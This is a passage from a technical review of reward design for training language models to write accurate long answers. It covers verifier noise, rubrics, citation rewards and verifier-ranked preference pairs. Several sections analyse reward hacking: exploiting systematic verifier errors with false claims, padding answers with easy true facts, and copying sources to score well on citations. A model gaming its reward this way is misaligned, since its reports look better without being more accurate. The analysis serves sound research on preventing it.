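If a claim needs two passages, a model that gives the right verdict and cites exactly those two gets 4 points. If it gives the right verdict but cites one of them and one irrelevant passage, it gets only 1.33, because $w$ is 0 and the overlap is one-third. A wrong verdict with both passages gets 2, which is more than the right verdict gets with poor evidence.

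Training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct this way raised its verdict accuracy on FEVER, which was not in the training data, from 62.8% to 69.6%. The share of claims with both the right verdict and the right evidence rose from 19.0% to 49.1%. When He and colleagues removed the evidence term, the model's evidence score rose for about 40 steps and then declined.

The trained model still struggled with contradicted claims, which is a serious weakness in a verifier whose main job is to catch false statements. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, it got both parts right for 14.8% of contradicted claims and 11.4% of supported ones. It reached 90.3% on claims without enough evidence, but for those the test didn't require it to find every passage. The test conditions were also favorable, since the team searched a fixed collection and kept only examples that GPT-4o had answered perfectly, about 70% of the total.

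### How much noise reaches the reward

Suppose that an answer has 30 claims, of which 27 are true. The verifier accepts a share $a = 0.9$ of true claims and a share $b = 0.2$ of false ones. If $p$ is the share of claims that are true, the expected measured precision is

$$m = ap + b(1-p) = b + (a-b)\,p$$

Here this gives 0.83 instead of the true 0.90. An error that lowers every score equally cancels in GRPO, so the random variation matters more. If verdict errors are independent, the standard deviation of the measured precision is

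$$\frac{\sqrt{27 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 + 3 \times 0.2 \times 0.8}}{30} \approx 0.057$$

Replacing a true claim with a false one lowers the expected score by only $(a-b)/30 \approx 0.023$. When two answers differ by one false claim, the more accurate one scores higher about 53% of the time and lower about 31% of the time, and they tie otherwise.

If all eight answers in a group have 27 true claims, the differences between their scores are noise, but GRPO still turns them into advantages of the usual size.

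Penalizing individual claims doesn't avoid the problem. On average, this verifier rejects 2.7 true claims and 2.4 false ones, so more than half of the penalties fall on true claims.

Still, random errors average out over many prompts. As long as $a$ is greater than $b$, more accurate answers score higher on average, and training should slowly favor them. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) added errors to the rewards for programming tasks. The best test score during training was 0.892 when 5% of correct programs failed the check and 5% of incorrect ones passed, and 0.869 when both rates were 30%.

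This is encouraging, but the experiment wasn't very sensitive. The best score was still 0.781 when both error rates were 50%, which makes the verdicts random. The scores also come from a single random seed. And each program passes or fails as a whole, while a long answer can contain dozens of claims.

### Errors that a model can learn to exploit

The calculation changes if the verifier's errors follow a pattern. For example, it might accept most false claims that attach a real figure to the wrong experiment. If this is one of ten equally common kinds of false claim, and the verifier accepts 92% of this kind but only 12% of each of the others, it still accepts 20% of false claims overall.

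If training shifts the answer's three false claims to the tenth kind, its expected score rises from 0.83 to 0.90 although it is no more accurate. An answer made up entirely of false claims of the tenth kind would score 0.92, higher than the 0.90 for an entirely true answer. After this shift, the verifier accepts 92% of the model's false claims instead of 20%, which developers would not have predicted from the error rate they measured before training.

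Controlled experiments on arithmetic, cited in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), give this some support. Systematic false acceptances left models stuck at a mediocre level or even made their performance collapse, while random ones did not. The damage depended on the pattern of the errors, not their overall rate. It is less certain that the same happens with long factual answers, because a model has to discover a weak spot in the checker before it can exploit it.

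A checker that consistently rejects true claims also distorts training. Song and colleagues found that the claims VeriScore accepts read like encyclopedia entries and closely match the wording of a search result. It often marks a claim as unsupported if checking it requires expertise or inference from many documents, such as the claim that Germany is maintaining its competitive edge in a changing world. A model trained on these verdicts could learn to leave out conclusions that combine several sources, which are much of the reason people commission research reports.

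Real verifier errors seem to repeat. When Pavlíček and colleagues sent the same 293 requests to their judge again in the easy condition, 20 verdicts changed, but only 11 switched between right and wrong. So at least 67 of the original 78 errors, which include errors on claims without reference evidence, were repeated. Checking every claim several times with the same judge would therefore remove few errors.

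Using different judges may not remove these errors either. The team gave ten models the same passages for 215 claims that the datasets labeled as supported or refuted. On average, the models answered "not enough information" 22% of the time. If they had abstained independently, we would expect seven or more of them to give this answer on fewer than one claim, but they did so on 26. Some of these abstentions may have been reasonable, because the team hadn't checked whether the passages were sufficient. But if most models make the same error on a claim, a majority vote will repeat it.

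### The cost of checking during training

Checking is also slow and expensive. Song and colleagues paid $1,038 to score 400 answers with their original version of VeriScore, or about $2.60 per answer. A training run with 500 steps, 64 prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt produces 256,000 answers. At that price, checking them all would cost about $660,000.

Prices have fallen since then. In *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (2026), a study of medical answers, 27,751 verdicts from a GPT model cost $149.82, about half a cent each. At that price, with 30 claims per answer, the verdicts for the same training run would cost about $41,000, not counting the cost of extracting claims or running searches.

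GRPO can't update the model until the rewards arrive, so slow checking delays training. The original VeriScore took about two minutes per answer, mostly because it worked through the steps one after another. Chen and colleagues cut this to under five seconds by extracting and judging claims in batches and running the searches at the same time. Checking 256,000 answers one by one would then take about 15 days instead of 356, and a developer can shorten that further by checking many answers in parallel.

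Another way to save time is to do less work per claim. *EAVer* reports that checking claims separately leads to repeated searches for similar evidence. *OpenFC* (2026) trains its verifier with a small extra reward for efficient searching, worth at most 0.15 points, compared with up to 1 point for the verdict. The low limit makes sense because a larger reward could teach the verifier to stop before it has found the evidence. *VeriFastScore* (2025) trains a faster scoring model on VeriScore's claims and verdicts, though the model probably learns some of VeriScore's consistent errors too.

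Using a cheaper source of evidence can also change the verdicts. To save money, Huang and Chen replaced SAFE's Google searches with Wikipedia searches when they evaluated FactAlign. Their counts correlated with SAFE's at 0.93 for supported claims but only 0.82 for unsupported claims, which are the ones a factuality penalty would target.

Developers can avoid the delay by checking answers before training starts. In one of their comparison methods, Chen and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of about 4,000 prompts and scored them with VeriScore. For each prompt they chose the two answers with the largest gap in factual precision, provided that the gap exceeded 0.1 and the lengths differed by no more than about 10%. This produced 3,700 pairs for DPO, and VeriScore had to check only about 40,000 answers. But the scores cover only what the model wrote before training, so they give no feedback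 on new kinds of error that appear later.

Storing results is a compromise between the two. *JURY-RL* (2026), which uses a slow program to check mathematical proofs, reports that the extra time per training step shrank as more of the results were already stored. Storing results should also save time when checking factual claims, because answers to the same prompt often make the same claims. But if the verifier makes a random error on a claim and stores the verdict, the error will recur every time the model repeats that claim.

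## How can a reward notice evidence that was left out?

A verifier checks only the claims an answer makes. In the invented report on street lamps, adding the omitted fact that one in five new lamps had failed early would barely change factual precision. Deleting everything except one true sentence would raise precision to 100%.

Training on precision alone can make answers less complete. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang et al., 2025) used GRPO to reward a 14-billion-parameter model for the share of its claims that FActScore accepted. On LongWiki, a benchmark based on Wikipedia, precision rose from 53.2% to 64.7%, but recall, the usual term for coverage in this research, fell from 50.3% to 47.2%. Papers differ on what an answer should cover.

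A comparison can penalize an omission only if another rollout contains the missing fact and the judge treats it as important. Other methods give the reward a separate standard for what an answer should contain.

### Counting supported claims

The simplest standard is a number. F1@K rewards an answer for making supported claims up to a target $K$, without using any information about the question. With $S$ supported and $N$ unsupported claims,

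$$\text{precision} = \frac{S}{S+N}, \qquad \text{recall} = \min\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

An answer with no supported claims scores 0. While $S$ is at most $K$, the score simplifies to $2S/(S+N+K)$.

Suppose that $K$ is 40 and a report on the new migraine drug omits the main clinical trial.

| Version of the report | Supported | Unsupported | Precision | Recall | F1@40 |
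|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 2 | 91% | 50% | 0.65 |
| Adds the trial's main result | 21 | 2 | 91% | 53% | 0.67 |
| Adds 20 true facts about the history of migraine instead | 40 | 2 | 95% | 100% | 0.98 |

The padded report gets a nearly perfect score even though it omits the trial. Every supported claim counts the same, so a model can raise its score by adding whichever true claims are easiest to produce.

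F1@K also rewards guessing. When an answer is below the target, adding a claim raises the expected score if the claim's chance of being accepted by the verifier is more than half the current score. For the original report, any claim with at least a one-in-three chance would raise the expected score. This may help explain why FactAlign, which used F1@100 to label answers, made Gemma 2B's answers so much longer.

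*VERIFACT* argues against a fixed $K$ because questions require different numbers of facts. With $K = 40$, a complete and accurate answer to a question that needs ten facts scores only 0.4, while an answer to a question that needs 200 facts can get full marks with 40.

Counting claims offsets the pressure to write less. When Li and colleagues added the number of claims to their FActScore reward, recall on LongWiki was 61.6% instead of 47.2%, and precision was 56.8%, still above where it started. But that test measures recall by the number of supported claims, up to 32, so it can't show whether the additional claims were important.

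### Comparing with reference facts

A better standard is a set of facts that belong in an answer to the particular question. Recall is then the share of those reference facts that the answer covers. To measure it, a program has to extract claims without losing the connections between them. Liu and colleagues found that SAFE missed an average of 1.24 relations per answer, such as one event causing another. Their method, VeriFact, therefore adds a repair step:

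1. SAFE's method splits the answer into claims.
2. Three language models look for incomplete claims and missing relations, and a flag from any one of them is enough.
3. A model adds the missing context to incomplete claims and writes new claims for the missing relations.
4. A verifier checks the results against Google Search.

On answers chosen because they had many such problems, VeriFact covered 87.1% of the facts that human annotators wrote down, compared with 77.5% for SAFE. The repairs also affect precision. When annotators completed claims by hand, 24.9% of the repaired claims got a different verdict, and the number of supported claims fell sharply.

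Liu and colleagues built FactRBench, a benchmark with reference facts for 1,096 questions. They took 649 of the questions from people's conversations with language models. Four models answered each of these, and every claim that passed VeriFact's check became a reference fact. The other 447 questions came from Reddit forums such as r/askscience, and their reference facts came from highly rated human answers.

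GPT-4o's recall was 77.1% when the reference facts came from model answers and 16.5% when they came from human answers. The first figure is inflated because GPT-4o had contributed some of the reference facts. But Mistral-123B, which contributed none, also dropped, from 67.3% to 16.6%. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to the greater diversity of human answers. The two sets also use different questions, and a popular Reddit answer can contain asides that a good answer doesn't need. Still, reference facts taken from model answers may make an answer look much more complete than it is.

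One example from the benchmark resembles the one-sentence report on street lamps. Asked why English was not the official language of the United States, Llama 3.1 70B confirmed that the country had no official language but didn't explain why. The reference facts included concerns about excluding immigrants and about discrimination. The answer's precision was 100% and its recall was 33.7%.

Reference facts are hardest to collect for open-ended requests, which research systems often receive. Liu and colleagues removed questions with many legitimate answers, such as one about the ten best restaurants in Tokyo, because nobody could compile a complete set of facts for them. They also acknowledge that the reference sets may omit relevant facts and that VeriFact needs many model calls.

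### Criteria that change during training

A rubric can list required points without trying to include every relevant fact. In DR Tulu, Shao and colleagues score answer $y$ as

$$S(y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k J_k(y)}{\sum_{k:\, w_k > 0} w_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $J_k(y)$ is the judge's score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Weights can be negative, so a criterion can also penalize a fault. The rubric changes during training:

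1. Before training, a program searches the web using the question, and GPT-4.1 writes the first criteria from the results. These criteria remain throughout.
2. At each training step, GPT-4.1 reads the rollouts, the evidence they retrieved and the existing criteria. It writes new criteria that reward useful knowledge found in the rollouts or penalize common faults.
3. GPT-4.1-mini scores every rollout on the criteria.
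4. The program drops new criteria on which all rollouts score the same and keeps those with the widest spread of scores.

If one of eight rollouts finds the audit with the failed lamps, GPT-4.1 can turn the failure rate into a criterion, and the other seven reports then lose points for omitting it. A preference judge would have to notice the difference without this help. But if no rollout mentions the failures, even a criterion from the initial search has no effect, because all eight reports receive the same penalty and it cancels out.

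Shao and colleagues compared three fixed rubrics by the model's average score on four benchmarks after 500 training steps. The average rose from 54.7 to 54.8 with one general rubric for all questions, to 55.6 with criteria written without a search, and to 56.7 with criteria based on a search. With search-based criteria, nearly all the improvement came from a benchmark on scientific literature, where the score rose from 73.4 to 82.8. Two of the other three scores fell slightly.

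In a longer run, removing the changing criteria lowered the average score by up to two points. The final DR Tulu model scored 65.6, compared with 53.9 before reinforcement learning. People wrote or checked these benchmarks' rubrics, so the scores are better evidence about omissions than a count of claims is. But they also reflect other qualities, including citations and how well the answer follows instructions.

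### Writing the question after the evidence

*DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) collects the evidence before writing the question. DeepSeek-V3.2 starts from a topic, divides it into smaller questions and retrieves documents for each one. Repeating this for up to three levels produces a tree with an average of 39 end points, or leaves. The model then selects about five leaves, combines them into one research question and writes about seven criteria. Some criteria require particular facts and come with supporting documents, while others require a comparison or conclusion.

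This makes it much easier to decide what an answer should contain, because the question and the rubric come from the same evidence. An answer can still omit everything in the other 34 leaves without losing points, which is partly intentional because many leaves are redundant or peripheral to the final question.

To test the trees, Zhu and colleagues kept the questions fixed and changed only the rubrics. After 75 training steps, the average score on three benchmarks was 67.1 with the full method, 65.6 without the final revision by GPT-5.1, 64.8 with criteria written from the question alone, and 63.3 with criteria based on a search. Shao and colleagues found the opposite order for the last two, so it isn't clear that a single search improves a rubric. The test also favors the trees because the questions came from them, which isn't true of real users' requests.

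The rubrics also helped detect false claims. Zhu and colleagues replaced three to five facts in each of 750 reports with plausible errors. The tree-based rubrics gave the original report a higher score in 93.9% of cases, compared with 86.8% for search-based rubrics. This test didn't remove any facts, so it doesn't measure how well the rubrics detect omissions.

DeepRubric's trained model averaged 68.3 on the three benchmarks after 750 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning. Zhu and colleagues compare this with a DR Tulu run that averaged 68.2 after 9,700 GPU-hours. Shao and colleagues' final model scored slightly higher, averaging 69.8 on the same benchmarks, but it took 27,000 GPU-hours. Part of DeepRubric's saving in GPU-hours may come from its faster local searches. Doubling DeepRubric's training data raised its average to 69.4.

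Zhu and colleagues warn that their sources, Wikipedia and a collection of scientific papers, may not cover specialized fields or fast-changing information well. The Wikipedia copy dates from 2018, so a tree based on it can't include later evidence.

### A checklist from the model's own knowledge

Li and colleagues take the required points from the model's own answers. Before training, the base model answers each question eight times, and a verifier checks their claims against Wikipedia. The supported claims become the checklist after duplicates and unimportant facts are removed.

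During training, a language model labels each item on the checklist as consistent with the new answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. If the counts are $C$, $X$ and $M$, two of the rewards are

$$R_{\text{recall}} = \frac{C}{C + X + M}, \qquad R_{\text{precision}} = \frac{C}{C + X}$$

A third reward comes from a small model trained on checked claims to estimate whether a claim is true, including claims that aren't on the checklist. Because none of these rewards needs a search, they took 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 for FActScore. The preparation took 20 hours, but developers can reuse the results.

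This method trains a model to include more consistently the facts that already appear in some of its answers. If a fact appears in 10% of the model's answers, there is a 57% chance that at least one of the eight samples contains it.

On LongFact, another benchmark for long answers, the method raised the recall of Qwen2.5-14B from 61.4% to 77.6% and its precision from 68.5% to 70.4%. With the two checklist rewards alone, recall rose to 72.9% but precision fell to 67.2%. With the third reward alone, recall on LongWiki fell from 66.1% to 36.9% as precision rose from 43.5% to 72.4%. Combining the rewards avoided some of the losses that each part caused alone. But recall on these benchmarks again means the number of supported claims up to a limit, so the improvement shows that the answers contained more true claims, not whether those claims were the most important ones.

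The checklist can't require a fact that the model hasn't learned. If the model has never encountered the lighting audit, none of its eight answers will contain the failure rate, except by a lucky guess. Li and colleagues accept this limit because they aim to make the model express what it has already learned honestly, not to teach it new facts. They suggest adding retrieved evidence or human annotations where new knowledge is needed. A system that writes reports from web searches would need such additions.

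### Missing citations

DeepRubric has a separate reward for citations, adapted from DR Tulu. It divides the answer into claims and gives each one two scores. Recall is 1 if the cited source fully supports the claim, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. Precision is 1 if the source is relevant and 0 if it isn't. For a claim without a citation, a judge decides whether it needs one.

| Claim | Recall | Precision | F1 |
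|---|---|---|---|
| Cites a source that fully supports it | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cites a source that partly supports it | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cites an irrelevant source | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Needs a citation but has none | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Neither needs nor has a citation | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The statement that the town's lighting bill fell by 48% scores 0 without a citation and 1 with a link to the audit. If $\bar{F}_1$ is the average over all claims, the citation reward is

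$$R_{\text{cite}} = 0.6\,\bar{F}_1 + 0.4\,R_{\text{format}}$$

The second part checks that citations refer to documents the system retrieved, and it gives more points for spreading citations through the report and using at least six different sources.

The citation reward makes up 20% of DeepRubric's total reward, and the rubric makes up 50%. In a report with 30 claims, adding one missing citation raises the total by about 0.004 through $\bar{F}_1$. Fully meeting one of seven equally weighted rubric criteria raises the total by about 0.07, or 18 times as much. The reward for fixing an individual citation is therefore weak.

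A model can also raise its citation score without better evidence. General remarks that need no citation get full marks, so adding them raises the average. The judge's instructions describe a fully supported statement as almost identical to parts of the source, which favors copying. Shao and colleagues mention word-for-word copying as a kind of reward hacking that DR Tulu's negative criteria can suppress.

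During DeepRubric's reinforcement learning, citation precision on the scientific benchmark rose from 83.9% to 91.5%, and citation recall rose from 61.4% to 72.2%. Other rewards were active at the same time, so these gains don't measure the effect of the citation reward alone. When Shao and colleagues continued one training run with and without their citation reward, the two versions performed comparably.

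### Who decides what is missing?

A model-written rubric can leave out the same evidence as a model-written answer. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a test with 1,147 difficult comparisons in which replacing model-written rubrics with human ones improved judges' accuracy by an average of 27%. The model-written rubrics tended to focus on features such as format and length and to neglect unstated requirements such as whether a plan was feasible.

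Access to evidence may partly make up for using a weak model to write the rubric. When Shao and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, the model DR Tulu started from, to write and apply the criteria, the average score after 1,000 steps was 58.3, compared with 59.6 with the GPT models.

*The Coverage Selection Gap* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) measured rubric omissions more directly, using legal due-diligence tasks, in which a reviewer reads documents about a deal and looks for problems. Experts had written 58 to 73 criteria for each of the four test tasks. A single call to GPT-5.6 Sol, given the instructions and documents, recovered about 78% of them.

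A broader system recovered about 87%. It also searched the documents separately for contract terms, names that appeared in several places, and stated facts. Each of these searches added 6 to 10 percentage points, while generating more criteria with the existing searches added at most 1.5. Repeating the same request to a model is therefore a poor way to find what it left out.

The broader system also produced between 336 and 478 candidate criteria per task, far too many for a practical rubric. When the team ranked them without using the experts' list, the top 60 covered only 35% of the experts' criteria. A different choice of 60 could have covered everything the full set covered. The ranking favored criteria that resembled many others, so it could easily discard an important point that appeared only once.

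These figures are rough because GPT-5.6 Sol also decided which criteria matched, and no person checked its decisions. Karkehabadi and colleagues call the exact sizes provisional and note that the experts' rubrics reflect professional judgment rather than a single correct standard. They still argue that the ranking problem is real because it appeared in all four tasks.

Evidence against a report's conclusion may be especially easy to leave out of a rubric. A search for the benefits of LED street lamps will mostly find benefits, and a model that writes criteria from those results is unlikely to include one about lamps that failed. It is unclear how often this happens. DeepRubric's instructions address this by requiring the tree to cover risks, failures and alternatives, but the five leaves DeepRubric finally selects may not cover them.

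*Rubricon* (2026) proposes a second check. A model writes an answer that satisfies the current rubric, a reviewer lists what the answer still lacks, and a model turns the valid gaps into new criteria. The instructions warn against adding criteria that matter only to one way of answering the question. This check could catch the omission of the failed lamps if the reviewer knows about them or searches for them.

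### Training on an incomplete rubric

Adding more required points to a rubric can make answers worse if the rubric doesn't also penalize errors. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded including particular content. One criterion, for example, required a statement that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy. Training raised the completeness score by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. A judge using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4%.

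*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why a more accurate judge doesn't fully solve this. Even if the judge applies every criterion correctly, the model can still add false or irrelevant claims that no criterion covers. (The two descriptions are similar enough that they may refer to the same experiment.)

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar result for medical consultations. Coverage rose by five points, but appropriateness fell by 28, and the trained model wrote four times as much. The damage appeared only on criteria the training reward had left out. Results varied by subject: two judges without a rubric both preferred the trained model in dialogue and writing, but they disagreed in science.

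## Can facts be checked before the answers are ranked?

Developers can check facts before ranking the answers. A judge can look up disputed points before choosing between two answers, or a verifier can score both answers and the one with the higher score is preferred. Both methods have improved on ordinary preferences in experiments, though the gains depend a lot on the details. The model in training still learns only which answer was preferred.

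### Checking where two answers disagree

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, built RewardAgent, which adds the results of factuality and instruction checks to the score from an ordinary reward model. A language model first reads the request and decides which checks it needs. For instructions such as a word limit, the system writes and runs a short program. For facts, it compares two answers:

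1. A model names a point on which the answers contradict each other.
2. It writes a search query that could settle the point.
3. It gathers evidence, either from a search engine or from its own memory.
4. It scores both answers for accuracy in light of that evidence.

Checking only where two answers contradict each other saves a lot of work. Two reports with 30 claims each contain 60 claims to check, while RewardAgent prompts the model to find one key contradiction. If the answers don't contradict each other, the model returns an empty list and there is nothing to look up.

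Reports A and C in the migraine example both give 2021 as the approval year, so RewardAgent would not look it up. This doesn't harm the ranking, because an error in both reports is no reason to prefer either one. The invented 73% in report A is a bigger problem. Report C doesn't mention how many patients stay on the drug, so the reports don't contradict each other on this figure, and a model that follows the prompt literally would not look it up. The scoring step does read both answers in full and might still catch the figure, but it would have no evidence to check it against.

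RM-Bench is a test that includes pairs of answers differing in factual correctness. On its harder half, the underlying reward model picked the right answer only 34.6% of the time, worse than guessing, while RewardAgent with GPT-4o mini reached 60.2%. When Peng and colleagues replaced the four steps with a single request to score each answer, accuracy over both halves fell from 73.1% to 54.0%, so much of the benefit came from isolating the disputed point.

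Those results used the model's memory as evidence. Adding Google search lowered the overall score from 72.5 to 70.3, and the score on JudgeBench, a test of knowledge questions, from 68.2 to 60.7. Peng and colleagues suspect that the search results contained irrelevant material. But a model's memory doesn't cover recent events, such as a drug approval last month, so a judge of research reports would need search to work better than it did here.

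Peng and colleagues also used RewardAgent, running on open models, to choose pairs for DPO. The model scored 54.8% on TriviaQA, a test of short factual questions, before this training and 55.3% after it. Training on pairs chosen by the reward model alone lowered the score to 51.6%. So the checks mostly prevented a loss, and the test covered short answers rather than reports.

### Giving the judge search and code tools

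In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) had their judge check every claim in both answers. Their fact-checking tool follows SAFE and runs up to three searches per claim by default. It would look up both the approval year and the 73%. The judge then reads the results and picks the better answer. If no tool seems useful for a pair, the system uses an ordinary judge instead.

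To test it, the team had GPT-4o mini write two answers of roughly five or eight sentences to each of 100 factual questions. They then put one to three errors into one answer by hand and corrected any obvious errors in the other. In a sample pair on the Leaning Tower of Pisa, one answer attributes the lean partly to "possibly sabotage".

With a simple prompt asking for the better text, GPT-4o picked the more accurate answer in 63% of pairs, and the tools raised this to 81%. With a more detailed prompt that had it write its own answer first, GPT-4o reached 78% without the tools and 80% with them, so a better prompt alone could provide most of the improvement. Human annotators picked the more accurate answer in 76.8% of pairs, excluding those they called a tie.

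The tools helped much more on hard programming problems, raising accuracy with the detailed prompt from 38% to 72%. Without tools, judges tended to prefer GPT-4's incorrect programs to correct ones from the dataset. On easy programming problems, where GPT-4-class judges were already above 97%, the tools lowered accuracy by up to nine points. The results for mathematics were mixed. The larger gain on hard programming problems may be partly because running a program gives fairly direct evidence that it works, whereas the judge has to interpret the results of a web search.

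Giving GPT-4o search and code tools without the fixed sequence of steps did not help noticeably on any of the team's tests, and GPT-4o often stopped giving its verdict in the required format. Newer models handle tools better, so the fixed steps may matter less now.

### Training a judge to search

Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OpenReward*, used GRPO to train a judge that reads two answers, calls search tools up to a limit, and picks one answer. If the choice is right, the judge gets a reward, even if it guessed, plus a bonus if it used suitable tools.

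The training requires many pairs of answers where the better one is known. Hu and colleagues produced 27,000 such pairs without human labels. A model writes a question based on a document, then answers it once with the document and once without. The answer written with the document counts as the better one. The table shows the percentage of new pairs on which judges agreed with such labels.

| Judge | Wikipedia | Science | Medicine |
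|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.2 | 46.6 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with tools | 72.5 | 54.6 | 42.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.6 | 49.2 | 51.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 with tools | 75.6 | 56.1 | 58.0 |
| RM-R1, trained on the same pairs, no tools | 66.0 | 73.0 | 65.0 |
| OpenReward (7 billion parameters) | 93.0 | 90.0 | 91.0 |

The trained judge did far better than the much larger models, but it had learned from pairs made in the same way as the test. Gemini's 36% on medical questions is strange because it means Gemini usually preferred the answer written from memory. That answer may have been more fluent or covered more topics, or the labels may be a poor guide to quality, since nobody checked that the answer written with the document was more accurate. RM-R1's scores suggest that a judge can learn part of the pattern without looking anything up.

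On two older benchmarks that were built differently, OpenReward averaged 78.5%, barely ahead of the 78.1% averaged by a judge without tools, which was trained on about 15 times as much data. The answers in OpenReward's own tests averaged about 600 tokens, so these results are weak evidence of how well it would judge full research reports.

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines judges that investigate first as those that perform explicit checks and use the findings in their verdict. *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation* (2026) describes a judge that compares two responses in both orders. It overturns its first verdict only if a separate pass confirms the new winner. That pass answers the question itself, then compares the responses with its answer. This method suits questions with one answer better than requests for a report.

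Checking doesn't settle every disagreement. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes two judges that agreed on the facts but weighed them differently. Both ran the same searches on an answer about film casts, read the same pages, and saw that the answer cited one page in a footnote without a clickable link.

### Letting the verifier pick the winner

If a verifier can score each answer, the developer may not need a judge at all. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, introduced this approach, now usually called FactTune:

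1. The model writes several answers to each prompt, ten for a biography or six for a medical question.
2. GPT-3.5 splits each answer into claims.
3. FActScore checks the claims against Wikipedia and gives each answer its factual precision.
4. In every possible pair of answers to a prompt, the one with the higher precision wins. Ties produce no pair.
5. DPO trains the model on the pairs.

Ten answers make 45 pairs, so 296 people were enough for up to 13,320 pairs of biographies.

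FactTune cut the average number of errors in Llama 2 7B's biographies from 5.2 to 2.0 and raised the number of correct facts from 12.2 to 17.1. In medical answers, errors fell from 6.8 to 3.5 and correct facts rose slightly. Meta's own chat version of the model, which had gone through ordinary preference training, made 6.4 errors per biography. FActScore supplied both the training signal and these counts, but human checkers also found that FactTune raised the accuracy of biographies by the older Llama 1 version from 58.2% to 84.6%.

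The style changed too. GPT-4 usually rated the new answers as less conversational, and some biographies gave accurate facts out of chronological order. A score based only on precision does not reward putting events in order.

A second version of FactTune needs no reference text. It turns each claim into a question, has a language model answer it 20 times, and scores the claim by the share of answers that match the most common one. This version also reduced errors in most tests, but a wrong year gets a perfect score if the model gives it all 20 times.

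These experiments used the same kinds of question for training and testing. *Beyond Under-Alignment* (2024) reports that training on factuality pairs improved biographies with most preference-learning methods, but that nearly all the methods did poorly on other kinds of request.

### Why the most accurate answer can be a bad example

Training a model to prefer more accurate answers can make it less accurate. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) let a copy of Llama 2 7B retrieve documents before writing biographies, which raised its factual precision from 39.1% to 55.4%. They then used the retrieval-based biographies as winners and the ordinary ones as losers. After DPO on these pairs, the model's precision without retrieval fell from 35.7% to 23.5%, and its errors per biography rose from 23.7 to 34.9.

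This likely happened because the preferred answers contained facts the model had never learned, so it imitated their level of detail by making details up. Pairs drawn from the model's own answers and scored with FActScore did raise precision, from 37.9% to 41.6%. OpenReward's pairs resemble the ones that failed, so they are safer for training a judge that can search than for training a model that writes answers without searching.

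FLAME, the resulting method, uses separate preference pairs for helpfulness and factual accuracy. For every instruction, the model scores answers for helpfulness, and those scores determine an ordinary preference pair. If the instruction calls for facts, a verifier also scores the answers for accuracy, and the most and least accurate form a second pair. The team discards that second pair if the two answers differ by more than half a point in helpfulness on a five-point scale. FLAME then uses DPO to train the model on both kinds of pair. In the earlier stage, where the model learns to imitate example answers, FLAME also replaces human examples with the model's own answers for factual instructions.

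The table shows results for biographies with Llama 2 70B. The last column gives the win rate on general instructions against the model trained on ordinary pairs.

| Training | Correct facts | Errors | Precision | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human answers only | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7% | 27.1% |
| Then ordinary pairs | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3% | 50.0% |
| Then factuality pairs | 19.8 | 23.9 | 47.1% | 40.8% |
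| Then both kinds of pair | 23.7 | 30.3 | 44.9% | 51.7% |
| FLAME (both kinds, own answers as examples) | 25.9 | 28.5 | 47.9% | 51.2% |

Ordinary preference training made the model much more helpful but added about eight errors per biography. Training on factuality pairs alone reduced errors but lost much of the gain in helpfulness. Combining the two kept the model's helpfulness and avoided some of the added errors.

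Even so, FLAME's biographies contain more errors than those of the model trained only to imitate human answers (28.5 versus 26.8). Precision improved because the number of correct facts grew faster than the number of errors. On the two other sets of factual requests, FLAME made fewer errors than that model.

### Keeping short answers from winning

If winners are chosen by precision, an answer consisting of one true sentence scores 100%. Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*, designed VERI-DPO to avoid this problem. Their task is to summarize a hospital stay from the patient's records.

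For each of 2,160 prompts, Llama 3.1 8B writes eight summaries. A verifier compares every claim with the records and labels it as supported, contradicted or not addressed. (The paper's label for contradicted claims is "Not Supported".) If a summary has $n$ claims, of which $S$ are supported, $X$ contradicted and $N$ not addressed, its score is

$$U = S - 3X - 0.5N + 0.25\min(n, 12) - 2dn - 2m$$

where $d$ is the share of repeated text and $m$ counts stock phrases about the summary itself. Three invented summaries without such faults show how the score works:

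| Summary | Supported | Contradicted | Not addressed | Share contradicted | $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 6.25 |
| Careful | 15 | 1 | 1 | 6% | 14.5 |
| Careless | 14 | 5 | 0 | 26% | 2 |

The short summary has the lowest share of contradicted claims, but the careful one has the highest score. To become a training pair, two summaries must also meet these conditions:

- Their scores differ by at least 2.
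- They differ by at most six claims.
- The winner has at most two contradicted claims, and the verifier is highly confident about at most one of them.
- The loser has at least one contradicted claim about which the verifier is highly confident.

The short summary can't form a pair with either of the others because it has too few claims. The careful and careless summaries can, if the verifier is confident enough about one of the careless summary's errors. In the actual data, 1,513 pairs met the conditions. The winners averaged 0.48 claims labeled contradicted and the losers 4.77, though both had almost the same total number of claims.

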